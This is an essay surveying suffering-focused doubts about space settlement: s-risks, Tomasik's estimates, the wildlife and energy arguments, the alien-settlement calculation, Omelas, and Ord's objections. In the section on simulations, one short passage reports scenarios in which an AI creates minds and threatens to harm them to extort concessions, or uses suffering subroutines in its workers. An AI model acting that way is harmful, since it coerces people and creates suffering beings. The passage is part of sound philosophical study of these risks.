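# Suffering-focused doubts about settling space, now or later

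## The claim, and how it differs from settling now or settling later

Space settlement, which most of the literature calls space colonization, is the large-scale, self-sustaining expansion of humans, their descendants or their machines beyond Earth. Its supporters disagree mainly about timing. Some want to begin as soon as rockets make it possible, while others want humanity to wait, perhaps for thousands of years, until it better understands what it is trying to achieve. A smaller group of writers doubts that settlement would be good, whether now or later. They give priority to reducing suffering and think a civilization spread over many worlds would probably contain far more of it than Earth ever could.

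### Suffering-focused ethics and its writers

The moral outlook behind this doubt is called suffering-focused ethics. In a general introduction to the subject, Knutsson and Vinding define it as the family of views that give foremost priority to reducing suffering, usually severe suffering rather than discomfort. They draw no sharp boundary around the family, because a view can be more or less suffering-focused.

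In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2023) distinguishes three versions of negative utilitarianism. On weak negative utilitarianism, happiness and suffering both count, but suffering counts for more. On lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, both also count, but some amount of suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. On strong negative utilitarianism, only suffering counts, and happiness is neutral.

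Many suffering-focused views are not utilitarian. Knutsson and Vinding cite a 1979 principle of Ohlsson's that forbids benefiting people with acceptable lives if this means someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. Other views combine a duty to reduce suffering with rights that protect life and autonomy. According to the Foundational Research Institute, a research group that did much to spread the term, most suffering-focused views hold that other things matter morally too.

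That institute now calls itself the Center on Long-Term Risk, and it publishes the essay that much of the later discussion grew out of. Brian Tomasik, who helped found the group, first wrote the essay in December 2011 and kept revising it until 2019. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik 2011) argues that settling space would more likely increase suffering than decrease it, even if human values stayed in control. Magnus Vinding defended the moral outlook at book length in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020). His own version, the Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering, gives priority to those who are or will be in extreme suffering. Vinding also co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, where Caleb Peppiatt wrote the most direct treatment of the subject, *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), during a research internship.

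### What an s-risk is

These writers use the term "s-risk", short for suffering risk, to mean a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth. In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor distinguish it from the older idea of an existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as one that threatens to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. Althaus and Gloor object that this definition groups an empty future with a horrible one.

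In Althaus and Gloor's example, a future already contains 10^35 happy individuals, and some event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. The unhappy individuals are only about one in ten billion of the population, so the event hasn't wrecked humanity's potential. Yet there are more than a million billion times as many of them as there are people alive today. Althaus and Gloor classify the event as an s-risk but not an existential risk, except in the weak sense that the future would have been better still had those beings been happy. Conversely, sudden and total extinction would be an existential catastrophe with hardly any suffering. A permanent dystopia full of agony would be both an existential catastrophe and an s-risk.

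Gottlieb uses the word more narrowly. He reasons that almost every life contains some suffering, so any large increase in population increases suffering, and it would be odd to call that a catastrophe in its own right. He reserves "astronomical" suffering for scenarios in which lives are on the whole vastly worse than they would otherwise have been. Althaus and Gloor's example would not seem to qualify, since nearly everyone in it is happy. The choice of definition therefore has some moral significance. Suffering-focused writers use the wider sense, which counts the victims' suffering without weighing the majority's happiness against it.

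### The case for going now

The expand-now position holds that settlement should begin as soon as possible, because delay wastes resources or leaves humanity exposed. Its most visible defender is Elon Musk. Fortune (2026) reported that the filing for SpaceX's stock market launch in May gave the company's mission as making life multiplanetary and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars". *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* (Folk, 2026) reports that in July Musk hoped to carry up to tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years, though he admitted the figure was outrageous when only about a dozen people had ever been there. *Elon Musk propone resguardar el conocimiento humano en la Luna y Marte* (Tribuna, 2026) reports that by December he was proposing to back up human knowledge on the Moon and Mars in case of a global catastrophe.

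Gottlieb sets out the argument behind the backup idea step by step. A catastrophe can end civilization only if it reaches every pocket of humanity. Settlements in space would make these pockets more independent, so a disaster in one would not necessarily cause a disaster in another. Settlement would therefore make it much less likely that any single event kills everyone. How much less likely is disputed. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks settlement is unlikely to lower extinction risk enough to matter in the way its advocates hope. Rendall's reply, *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), argues that a widely distributed species has better odds of survival.

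Even if the survival argument succeeds, it does not show when to settle space. Gottlieb points out that it is compatible with waiting for cheaper propulsion or more wisdom. To argue for settling space now, its defenders must also claim that the present is unusually dangerous.

The other argument for settling quickly is that delay wastes potential lives, though the standard text, *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003), argues for less haste than its title suggests. It estimates how many lives are lost with each second of delay. Bostrom takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, to contain about 10^13 stars. Advanced technology might draw 10^42 computing operations per second from each star, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. That gives room for roughly 10^38 simulated human lives per century, or about 10^29 per second. If one counts only biological humans, at ten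 billion per star, the loss still exceeds ten trillion potential lives per second of delay.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, though he grants that the argument so far seems to call for the greatest possible urgency. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades, so whether settlement happens at all matters far more than when. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so for a utilitarian who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

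He makes one exception, for "person-affecting" utilitarians, who care about people who exist or will exist anyway and see no loss in lives that never begin. They have a stronger reason to hurry, since people now alive will benefit from settlement only if it comes before they die. But they still have to weigh speed against the danger of a catastrophe that kills everyone first.

### The case for waiting

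If a delay of millions of years would lose so little, humanity could use some of that time to think. This is the wait-then-expand position, and its best-known form is the "long reflection", an idea from the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) lays out a three-phase strategy, which *What is existential security?* quotes. In it, humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low, then holds the long reflection, and then achieves its potential.

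MacAskill's reason for the middle phase is that even brilliant, morally serious people have been badly wrong about morality, as Aristotle was when he defended slavery. People today probably hold views that later generations will find just as abominable, and a civilization that spread to other stars would take those views with it. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces an interview in which MacAskill imagines a secure and far more knowledgeable society that spends tens of thousands of years working out what is of value, and in that time chooses "to not really do anything with respect to moving to the stars". Given a future of billions of years, he says, this is like taking a few minutes to think before choosing a career. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry lists proposed lengths from "centuries (or more)" up to millions of years.

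That entry also records an objection to the order of the phases, and traces it to Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson. Getting rid of nearly all existential risk would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about global government, enhancing human minds and settling space, which are the decisions the reflection was supposed to consider. If being secure includes having a backup on other worlds, settlement cannot wait until the reflection is finished.

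MacAskill has since loosened the idea, and no longer treats a long pause before expansion as essential. His Forethought essay *Viatopia* (January 2026) introduces "viatopia" as a name for any intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future. The long reflection is one proposal for such a state, and there may be others. The essay, written with the arrival of superintelligent AI in mind, lists provisional ingredients: very low catastrophic risk, a wide range of futures still open, people able and motivated to reflect on their values, and institutions stable enough to protect all this. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* (Brobin, 2026), his "Better Futures" series argues that the best possible future is probably a very narrow target, which makes it look harder to reach.

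### What the third camp doubts

Supporters of haste and supporters of patience agree on what success would look like. Bostrom calls it a "weak assumption" that the lives in a settled supercluster would be worth living, since anyone able to settle it could also provide at least minimally good conditions. Ord, in an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* podcast, is very optimistic about the future if humanity survives its risks. MacAskill is more guarded. He says that the future could be astronomically good or astronomically bad, and strictly speaking the long reflection could end in a decision not to settle space. But he wants humanity to wait so that it can reach the good future, which he considers enormously valuable.

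The suffering-focused writers doubt this valuation, some more radically than others. Bostrom's essay opens with suns "illuminating and heating empty rooms", which he presents as a loss. Knutsson and Vinding call the same emptiness "unproblematic, flawless, and peaceful", since nobody is there to miss anything. They add that a suffering-focused view does not depend on going that far, and Althaus and Gloor do not. Althaus and Gloor compare efforts to prevent extinction to buying lottery tickets over possible futures. A few tickets are utopias, many are happy worlds that contain serious suffering, and some contain suffering without precedent. Their example of a happy world with serious suffering is Omelas, Ursula Le Guin's fictional city that owes its happiness to one child's misery. The more weight a person gives to suffering, the worse the same lottery looks.

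The camp's reasoning comes down to three premises. None of these authors sets them out in quite this form.

1. Settlement would probably raise total suffering, meaning the amount of suffering alone, with no happiness subtracted from it.
2. The happiness that settlement would add does not make up for the added suffering.
3. Waiting does not reliably remove the danger.

Premise 1 is a forecast, to which Tomasik assigns a probability of about 70%. Premise 2 is a moral judgment. It is true by definition for a strong negative utilitarian, but someone with a weak view needs to know how much happiness and how much suffering are at stake before accepting it. Premise 3 combines a forecast about who will hold power later with a judgment about how far to trust them. It also makes this camp distinct, since someone who accepts the first two premises but thinks the problem will be solved with time has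 a reason to delay, and so belongs with MacAskill and Ord.

### How strong the conclusion is

From these premises a writer might draw any of three conclusions:

- Settlement would be bad at any date whatever.
- Settlement is bad in expectation at any foreseeable date.
- Settlement is bad unless people secure concern for suffering first.

The absolute claim is very hard to defend, even for someone who counts only suffering. If settlers relieved more suffering than they caused, say by helping animals on other planets, a strict negative utilitarian would have to welcome them. Ruling that out for all time would require a confidence about the far future that Tomasik doesn't claim to have. He writes that he remains uncertain whether settlement from Earth would be better or worse than the alternatives.

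His claim is about expectation. He can describe a future he would have reason to support, in which people weigh every moral argument carefully and the most compelling one prevails, but he doesn't think it likely. In his reading of history, power goes to those who are best at taking it, and concern for the powerless fades unless strong social pressure sustains it. He therefore doesn't think that waiting would by itself make settlement safer. Still, he advises bargaining with settlement's supporters rather than fighting it.

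Peppiatt's book makes the conditional claim that humanity ought not to begin irreversible settlement "unless and until" it can show that robust constraints against suffering work. The argument rests on a general rule that one ought not to take a step now if four conditions hold: the step is effectively irreversible, it carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophe, nobody can reliably prevent that catastrophe under present conditions, and postponing the step gives up no comparable benefit. Bostrom's arithmetic unexpectedly helps with the last condition, because it implies that delay sacrifices very little.

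The book's scope is narrower than its title suggests. Caleb Peppiatt has explained that he means acts such as sending microbes to seed other star systems (directed panspermia), founding independent colonies that can expand further, and launching self-replicating probes. He leaves room for settlement within the Solar System, which he thinks people may be able to govern more reliably, so he is not mainly objecting to a lunar base that remains accountable to Earth. Althaus and Gloor are also close to the conditional claim. They ask people with suffering-focused values to work on what could go wrong in a cosmic future and not to obstruct those who want one.

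Doubting settlement "regardless of timing", then, means denying that the date determines whether we should settle space. Tomasik thinks the odds are bad for as far ahead as he can foresee. Peppiatt could accept a launch in any century if someone had first shown that the safeguards work.

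## Whether settling space would increase total suffering

The first premise is only about suffering, so it could be true even if a settled galaxy were wonderful for most of its inhabitants. Settlement adds minds, and almost any large population includes some that suffer. To lower the total, settlers would have to relieve or prevent more suffering than they added, either by helping beings who already live on other worlds or by settling space before others who would cause more suffering.

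Tomasik thinks there is about a 70% chance that settlement by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduced. This is a personal judgment, not one derived from data or a model. He lists ways settlement could cause suffering, looks for a corresponding way it could reduce suffering in each case, and finds most of these weaker. The estimate excludes happiness and any bargains that suffering-focused people might strike with settlement's supporters.

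Small failure rates matter because the possible populations are so large. Bostrom's computing figures allow for about 10^25 minds per star, and *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor 2017) cites an estimate that humanity could eventually reach tens of millions of galaxies. If one mind in a trillion lived in agony, each such star would hold ten trillion minds in agony, more than a thousand times today's human population. The first premise does not require what Sotala and Gloor call a "net suffering outcome", a time when mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones.

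### Wildlife, and missions to rescue it

Settlers could spread wild ecosystems by terraforming, which means changing a planet's atmosphere and chemistry until microbes, then plants and perhaps animals can live there. Directed panspermia means sending only microbes, without settlers. Tomasik (2014) objects in *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?* that predation, disease and early death pervade ecosystems on Earth, and that new ecosystems would probably repeat them. Some people still regard spreading life as a duty. Michael Mautner, whose "panbiotic ethics" Tomasik discusses, wants to maximize the amount of living matter over the whole future, measured in kilogram-years.

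In *To seed or not to seed*, Soryl and Sandberg (2025) think humans could soon attempt to seed other planets with life. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, they think a one-kilogram container of freeze-dried bacterial spores would be enough, and that genetic modification could speed up later evolution about a thousandfold. They also estimate that each year of delay puts about a billion potentially habitable planets out of reach forever, because the universe is expanding. They still want a temporary moratorium, since sentient life might evolve on the seeded planets and suffer on an astronomical scale.

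Seeding a planet with microbes adds suffering only if something that can suffer evolves there, and nobody knows how often microbes evolve into animals. Tomasik doubts that biology will matter most in the long run. Terraforming would take at least thousands of years, and he expected human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred at most. Many researchers now expect human-level AI within decades. Digital minds don't need a breathable atmosphere, so an earlier arrival would strengthen his case for worrying more about them than about life on a terraformed Mars.

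Settlers could also help any wildlife that already lives on other worlds, rather than spreading more. The philosopher David Pearce coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for expeditions that would relieve such suffering. Tomasik likes the idea but doubts that it would help much. Nobody has found extraterrestrial life, and whatever exists may be mostly bacteria and plants, or creatures without emotions like ours. Environmentalists might ask settlers to leave alien habitats alone, and others might refuse to spend the energy on a rescue unless they also wanted the planet's minerals.

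Tomasik thinks seeding has the advantage in each respect. We know that animals from Earth can feel. Planets that could support life may considerably outnumber those that already have it. And a capsule of microbes is much easier to send than a probe that can manage an unfamiliar ecosystem. The last comparison seems the most reliable, while the claim about the number of planets is a guess. None of this shows that people will want to seed planets, and Tomasik hopes that most won't.

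The astronomer Milan Ćirković points out in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that if humanity never leaves Earth and eventually dies out, wild animals will go on suffering here and on any other planets that have them. He is right, but this counts in favor of settlement only if settlers would intervene to reduce that suffering.

### The energy argument

Even if they did intervene, and every planet they could reach had animals in need of help, Tomasik still expects total suffering to rise. Life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilization that captured much more of that energy could run far more minds than the planet ever held.

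He gives no figures, but they follow from Earth's size and its distance from the Sun. Earth is about 6,371 kilometers in radius and orbits at about 149.6 million kilometers. The share of sunlight that it intercepts is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as its orbit:

(6,371 / (2 × 149,600,000))² ≈ 1 / 2.2 billion

Settlers might abolish all the wild-animal suffering on a planet like Earth, then use its star's entire output to run minds. Total suffering would still rise unless those minds contained at least 2.2 billion times less suffering per unit of energy than the biosphere contained per unit of sunlight it received. The factor is 22 million if the settlers use 1% of the star's output, and about 2,200 if they use one millionth. If a star has no inhabited planet, there is no suffering to abolish, so any suffering among the new minds adds to the total.

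Tomasik's argument is a good reply to anyone who expects rescue missions alone to offset the suffering that settlement would add. It is less convincing as a forecast, because settlers need not use a star's energy to run minds at all. They might also learn to build minds that cannot suffer. Pearce has argued for minds motivated by "gradients of bliss", which would move between better and worse degrees of well-being without being in pain. If every new mind were like that, adding more of them would not increase total suffering. Tomasik's argument therefore depends on what a very powerful civilization would choose to compute.

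### Simulations and suffering subroutines

Tomasik expects such a civilization to run sentient simulations, which are detailed enough that the beings in them have experiences. Scientists might simulate evolution on many kinds of planets to learn what aliens are likely to be like, and so recreate countless short and painful animal lives. Rival AI systems might simulate wars in fine detail while planning for them. Nature lovers might want a realistic forest in which prey feel pain when predators bite them. Sotala and Gloor add simulated humans whom an AI studies and then destroys, and minds that an AI creates and threatens to harm in order to extort concessions from someone who cares about them.

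Aliens might be running such simulations already, and human settlers could perhaps persuade them to be kinder. Tomasik takes this possibility seriously because he suspects humans are more empathetic than the average civilization. He admits the suspicion is partly circular, since people tend to agree with the morality they grew up with. Human settlers could also add to suffering through their own simulations, because they would tend to simulate beings like themselves, which are more likely to be sentient than whatever a random alien civilization would simulate.

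A suffering subroutine is a part of a larger computation that works enough like pain in a brain to count as suffering, even if no creature is being simulated. Sotala and Gloor reason that evolution may have produced pain because it is a simple way to steer behavior, and that an AI designing worker robots or software agents might use it for the same reason. They also suggest why such workers might have bad feelings without good ones. According to a theory by the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as flight from danger, while positive emotions encourage open-ended exploration that builds skills and relationships. A controller that wanted only obedient workers would therefore have more use for negative emotions.

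How much of this would happen depends on what suffering requires, which nobody knows. If very simple algorithms can suffer, a careless civilization would create enormous numbers of sufferers without noticing. There would be far fewer if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed.

There are also reasons to expect less digital suffering than Tomasik does. Sotala and Gloor report Ben West's argument that people who cause suffering are generally "not evil, just lazy". Factory farms exist because they produce meat cheaply, and if growing meat from cell cultures became cheaper, the farms would close for the same reason. Machines have already reduced the demand for slave labor in this way. West concedes that efficiency could also increase suffering, for example through game worlds full of sentient characters.

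Sotala and Gloor think that a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human, might become powerful enough to prevent nearly all of these outcomes if it had humane goals. But they warn that nearly correct values could be worse than completely alien ones. Some people in Victorian London opposed anesthesia in childbirth because they thought it might cause improper dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to attitudes like that could preserve a great deal of pain.

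### Whether settlement is the real danger

Most of these harms depend more on computing power than on people living on other planets. Tobias Baumann (2020), in *Thoughts on space colonisation*, shares the suffering-focused outlook but doubts that settlement is the right thing to worry about. He compares space to Antarctica, where people could live permanently. Travel there is no longer especially difficult, but it has only a few research stations because hardly anyone wants to stay. Other planets are even less hospitable, and humanity isn't short of land, since there are unused fields within thirty miles of central London. He expects large settlements only if something changes, such as the spread of a morality that favors creating as many beings as possible, or competition that rewards whoever reproduces fastest.

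*Thoughts on space colonisation* argues that what matters is "the technological capacity to create large amounts of suffering", whatever happens to settlement or population size. It does not consider mines, exploration or small colonies to be s-risks. People who had no wish to live in space could still use its matter and energy to create vast numbers of sentient beings. It acknowledges, however, that factory farming grows with the human population, and that spreading wild animals could turn out to be much cheaper than spreading people.

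Baumann is right that the number of settlers is a poor measure of the danger, but the energy argument limits his point. A civilization confined to the sunlight that falls on Earth has about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, whatever its technology. Technology determines whether anyone can create suffering minds, and expansion increases how many they could create. Expansion by machines also counts as settlement in the sense used here, so his disagreement with Tomasik is smaller than it first appears.

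### Many unlikely routes

Each of these scenarios is speculative. But Althaus and Gloor argue in their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that if there are many routes to astronomical suffering, at least one may be likely even when each is improbable. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Althaus and Gloor also cite psychological research that found people tend to underestimate such combined probabilities, sometimes rating "any of these" as less likely than a single item on the list.

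The example overstates the risk if the routes are correlated, and several of them probably are. If digital minds cannot be conscious, neither sentient simulations nor suffering subroutines are possible. Ten perfectly correlated routes with a 10% chance each would have a combined chance of only 10%. The argument also applies to unforeseen ways of relieving suffering. So it makes the possibility of a catastrophe hard to dismiss, but it doesn't establish that settlement would increase total suffering.

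Other writers have added to the list. *Risks of space colonization* (Kovic, 2021) lists conflict among the main dangers, and wars between settlements could cause immense suffering. Peppiatt covers factory farming, planets seeded with life, totalitarian colonies and digital minds, and ends his chapters on these risks with estimates, which he describes as illustrative, of how much suffering each might involve. He then judges the risks by how hard they are to prevent, how feasible the technology is, how large the harm could be and how likely it is. This lets readers compare risks as different as a cruel colony and a galaxy of simulations.

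Tomasik also considers discoveries that nobody has thought of yet, and he suspects that one of these will matter more than everything else. He expects that most could either increase or reduce suffering. For instance, if people found a huge new source of computing power, most would want to use it to create more minds, and some of those minds might suffer terribly. But he describes one possible discovery that would mainly reduce suffering. He gives perhaps a 10% chance that, after enough reflection, he would come to see suffering in ordinary physical processes throughout the universe. An advanced civilization might then be able to alter those processes without sacrificing much else that people value.

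### If aliens would settle space instead

Others might settle space if humans don't, so the alternative to human settlement may not be the mostly empty universe assumed so far. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* lists possible settlers if humans died out: aliens, a later civilization descended from another animal on Earth, or an uncontrolled AI that humans had built. Ćirković argues that anyone worried about s-risks should be reluctant to leave space to aliens, who could be better than humans at inflicting suffering.

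In a small calculation, Tomasik assigns a value of −0.5 to settlement guided by human values and −1 to settlement by aliens. P is the probability that aliens will come if humans don't settle. If human settlement were certain to stay guided by human values, settling would be better whenever P exceeded 0.5.

But human values may lose control. Let Q be the probability that uncompassionate forces take over Earth's expansion, in which case it is as bad as the alien kind. The expected values are then:

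- Earth settles: −1 × Q − 0.5 × (1 − Q) = −0.5 − 0.5Q
- Earth stays home: −P

Settling is better only if P, the probability that aliens would otherwise come, is greater than 0.5 + 0.5Q. If Q is 0.5, P must be greater than 0.75. Tomasik suspects that Q is higher than 0.5, given how often power has changed hands on Earth. If Q is 0.8, P must be greater than 0.9.

He then lets the harm from an uncontrolled AI, H, differ from the harm from ordinary aliens, where H is negative or zero. If aliens are as likely as humans to lose control to such an AI and Q is 0.5, settling is better only if P is greater than (H − 0.5)/(H − 1).

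| Harm from an uncontrolled AI (H) | Settling is better only if P exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.75 |
| −10 | about 0.95 |

The threshold rises because a terrible AI makes the difference between human and alien compassion matter less. Both civilizations run the same risk of losing control of their AI, and staying home leaves some chance that nobody expands. Tomasik doubts that H would be zero. An AI whose only goal was making paperclips might wipe out suffering wildlife as it spread, but it would probably also use scientific experiments and intelligent workers, some of whom could suffer.

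Every input to this calculation is a guess. Tomasik chose −0.5 for the sake of argument, and a different value would move the 0.75 threshold considerably. It would fall to 0.55 if human settlement were only a tenth as bad as the alien kind, and rise to 0.95 if it were nine-tenths as bad. He also thinks human settlement could be the worse of the two, because human-built minds would be more likely to suffer in ways we recognize. If so, no value of P would justify settling. P depends on why we see no aliens, which nobody can explain with confidence. He finds a P above 75% hard to defend, though he acknowledges an argument that it is quite high. This uncertainty is one of his main reasons for remaining unsure whether settlement would be better or worse.

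The calculation also omits any suffering that aliens already endure. A reviewer of Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* argues that including it favors expansion. The universe may contain alien animals that tear each other apart, alien societies with their own wars and genocides, and alien s-risks that are already spreading. The reviewer thinks any s-risk that humans brought on themselves would be tiny by comparison, so someone who cares only about suffering should want humanity to expand into space and help.

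The reviewer's case seems weak for alien wildlife, given the energy argument. If suffering per unit of energy were equal, minds running on the full output of one Sun-like star would suffer as much as 2.2 billion biospheres like Earth's. The case is stronger for aliens who already use whole stars, since the suffering they cause could match anything that humans would add. But to reduce that suffering, settlers would have to persuade or defeat a civilization at least as powerful as their own. Peppiatt devotes a chapter to extraterrestrials and rejects the idea that humanity could reliably relieve their suffering by settling space.

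## Whether happy lives could make up for the added suffering

Settlement would probably add a great deal of happiness along with any suffering, and most people would want to weigh one against the other. Suffering-focused writers doubt that the happiness would outweigh the suffering, and some deny that it could ever make up for the worst suffering. Several of them begin with Omelas, the city in Ursula K. Le Guin's short story whose happiness depends on the misery of one child.

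### Omelas in space

In Le Guin's 1973 story, the happiness of the city of Omelas depends on the misery of one child, who is kept starving in a locked, dark room. Everyone in the city knows about the child, and that rescuing it would end their happiness. Most people learn to live with this, but a few leave and never come back.

Tomasik argues in *Omelas and Space Colonization* that anyone who thinks Omelas shouldn't exist ought to reconsider their support for settling space. He expects the real future to have a far higher ratio of suffering to happiness than Omelas, a joyful city where one child suffers, so he thinks even people who would accept Omelas should hesitate.

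One objection is that the child's misery in Omelas is certain, while suffering in space is only a risk, and a future civilization might abolish suffering altogether. Tomasik replies that the citizens of Omelas don't want the child to suffer either, but they can't have their paradise without it, just as settlers can't have theirs without some chance of disaster. This is a fair answer to anyone who appeals to good intentions, but the cases still differ, because a settled future might have no victims. Someone who rejects Omelas still has to decide how much risk of a far worse future they would accept for the chance of a paradise without victims.

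It is also unclear what the story shows. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *The weight of suffering* (2022), thinks readers sympathize with those who leave because the citizens use the child as a means to their own happiness, which many people consider wrong whatever the benefits. He imagines a variant in which the child lives in a far-off country and her misery does nothing for Omelas, but rescuing her would destroy the city. In that case, he no longer feels that the city's happiness is too little to justify leaving her there. If he is right, the story counts against settlers creating suffering minds for labor or research, but is less relevant to suffering that settlers merely fail to prevent.

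### Buying happiness with suffering

In a chapter of *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding asks the reader to imagine torturing one person on television for the enjoyment of billions. If enough happiness can always outweigh suffering, the torture becomes a duty once the audience is large enough. To test whether the objection is only to using people, he compares two buttons. The first makes A torture B to give great pleasure to C, who knows nothing about it. The second makes A torture B to spare C from even more torture. Both use B in the same way, but Vinding thinks only the second could be permissible, however much pleasure the first would give C.

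He also draws on Derek Parfit's "compensation principle", which holds that benefits to someone who is already well off cannot compensate for another person's burdens. Parfit called it "clearly true", except when the benefits go to someone the burdened person loves. But he later wrote that good lives could compensate for some bad ones.

The principle lets people accept pain for the sake of their own later happiness. Vinding thinks the case against trading suffering for happiness is much stronger when one being suffers and another benefits. Settling space would involve many trades of this kind, because the settlers who enjoyed the galaxy would not be the ones who suffered in its simulations.

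### The exchange rate

Vinding asks whether extremely happy lives for 99.999999% of a population of 10^32 could justify lives full of extreme suffering for the rest. The rest are one person in a hundred million, a share that would be about eighty people today. In a population of 10^32, they number 10^24, more than a hundred trillion times as many people as are now alive.

Each sufferer in this example has about 100 million happy counterparts, so anyone who thinks that 100 million very happy lives can outweigh one life of extreme suffering should be willing to create this future. Requiring a higher ratio lowers the number of sufferers allowed, but that number still rises in proportion to the population. If someone requires R happy lives for each life of extreme suffering, a population of N can include up to N / (R + 1) sufferers before it counts as bad. If R is a trillion, a population of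 10^32 can include about 10^20 sufferers, which is more than ten billion times the number of people alive today.

A fixed exchange rate that looks very cautious on Earth therefore permits more torture in space than would fit on an Earth covered with torture chambers. Vinding calls the question of why benevolent people would allow the creation of so much more suffering "the problem of evil 2.0", after the old problem of why a benevolent God would create so much of it.

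A defender of fixed rates can reply that the happiness has grown in proportion to the suffering. If eighty wretched lives wouldn't make a world of eight billion regrettable, it isn't obvious why the same proportion would make a larger world regrettable. Vinding's example shows how much people must accept if they hold to a fixed rate, but someone who finds the small world acceptable may accept the large one too.

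People can agree on the forecast and still disagree about whether to settle space, because they trade happiness against suffering at different rates. In an online discussion, Tomasik granted that at ordinary people's rates the expected happiness of the future might exceed its expected suffering by a factor of between 2 and 50. But he called those rates "insane", since they amount to accepting a minute of medieval torture for a few days or weeks of good life. At his own rate, the future is almost certainly negative in expectation. If his range is right, someone who gives suffering slightly more than twice its ordinary weight might reject the future, and someone who gives it more than fifty times its ordinary weight certainly would.

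Everyday choices give some support to the ordinary rates for weighing happiness against suffering. People treat a pet's painful but curable injury instead of having the animal killed, and they have children who they know will sometimes be in pain. But in both cases the one who suffers also gets the good life, so these choices don't show what people would accept when the happiness goes to someone else.

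Tomasik has also changed his own view of how much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering. When he read Le Guin's story in 2006, he concluded that the city's joy made up for the child's suffering. He reports that in 2013 he came to think happiness had no intrinsic value, and that by 2022 he again gave it "a tiny bit", though never enough to compete with extreme suffering. He has thought about this for a long time and still changed his mind twice, so nobody should be very confident in a particular number.

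### Ord's objections

The most widely read attack on these views, Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, treats happiness and suffering as equally important in principle. It describes a world of love and joy with no suffering that is about to lose nearly everything good, leaving its people with muzak and potatoes as their only pleasures. Under strong negative utilitarianism, there is no reason to prevent this, since nobody would suffer.

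Letting happiness break ties between outcomes with equal suffering doesn't help much. If no amount of happiness can outweigh even the smallest suffering, then preventing one person from pricking a thumb on a rose thorn would be reason enough to reduce a whole utopia to a bland existence of muzak and potatoes, even though that person thinks the smell of the rose was worth the pain.

On lexical threshold views, happiness can outweigh a pinprick but not extreme agony. Ord imagines a long series of pains running from agony down to a pinprick, each barely different from the next. If each pain is only finitely worse than the one below it, then agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick. Even if each of a thousand steps doubled the badness, agony would be 2^1000 times worse, which is still finite. Since some amount of happiness outweighs the pinprick, a vastly larger amount should outweigh the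 agony. The threshold view avoids this only if there is a sharp break somewhere in the series, such as a barely noticeable increase in pain that makes it infinitely worse. Ord finds this very unintuitive, though he can imagine someone accepting it.

Weak negative utilitarianism has no such break, but Ord doubts that "suffering counts more" has a clear meaning. If the units measure moral importance, a unit of suffering and a unit of happiness matter equally by definition. If they measure how much each affects a person's own well-being, the view can imply that something good for everyone is wrong. Suppose everyone would accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, this trade has a value of 10 − 50 = −40 and is wrong.

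I find this last objection hard to answer for a theory that applies its weights inside a single life.

It has less force against Parfit's principle, which lets people make such trade-offs for themselves and restricts only what some may gain when others bear the harm.

Threshold views also have an argument in their favor that owes nothing to Omelas. Mogensen starts from two claims that many people find plausible:

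- Some number of lives of torture is worse than any number of lives that are just barely not worth living.
- However many excellent lives a population gains, adding enough barely bad lives alongside them makes the outcome worse overall.

If one tortured life were no worse than some number k of barely bad lives, then any number of tortured lives would be no worse than k times as many barely bad ones, which contradicts the first claim. So one tortured life must be worse than any number of barely bad lives. And since enough barely bad lives outweigh any number of excellent ones, a single tortured life must also outweigh any number of excellent lives.

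The proof assumes that any two populations can be ranked, that the rankings are consistent, and that they don't depend on unaffected people. Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion. One way to avoid it is to accept that enough barely bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony. Another is to accept that some lives are good enough to justify any number of barely bad ones. Both claims are strange, so Ord's side has awkward commitments too.

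### Whether the future would be good on balance

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz make the best-developed case that the happiness would outweigh the added suffering. They first project today's world into space, but the result depends on how they weight animals. It is positive if they use the number of neurons, and negative if they use the square root of that number, which gives small wild animals more weight.

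Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more trust in an argument about motives. Future people may want what we would want on reflection, or things we consider neutral, but they are very unlikely to want exactly what we consider bad. Most suffering would then be a side effect, while much of the happiness would be deliberate. A mind designed for bliss should also produce far more welfare from the same resources than a worker whose feelings are incidental. They conclude that settlement has positive expected value on most views on which welfare matters, though not an overwhelming majority of them. They concede that settlement looks negative on strongly suffering-focused views, at least if space is otherwise empty, and that people who would leave Omelas might also reject the future.

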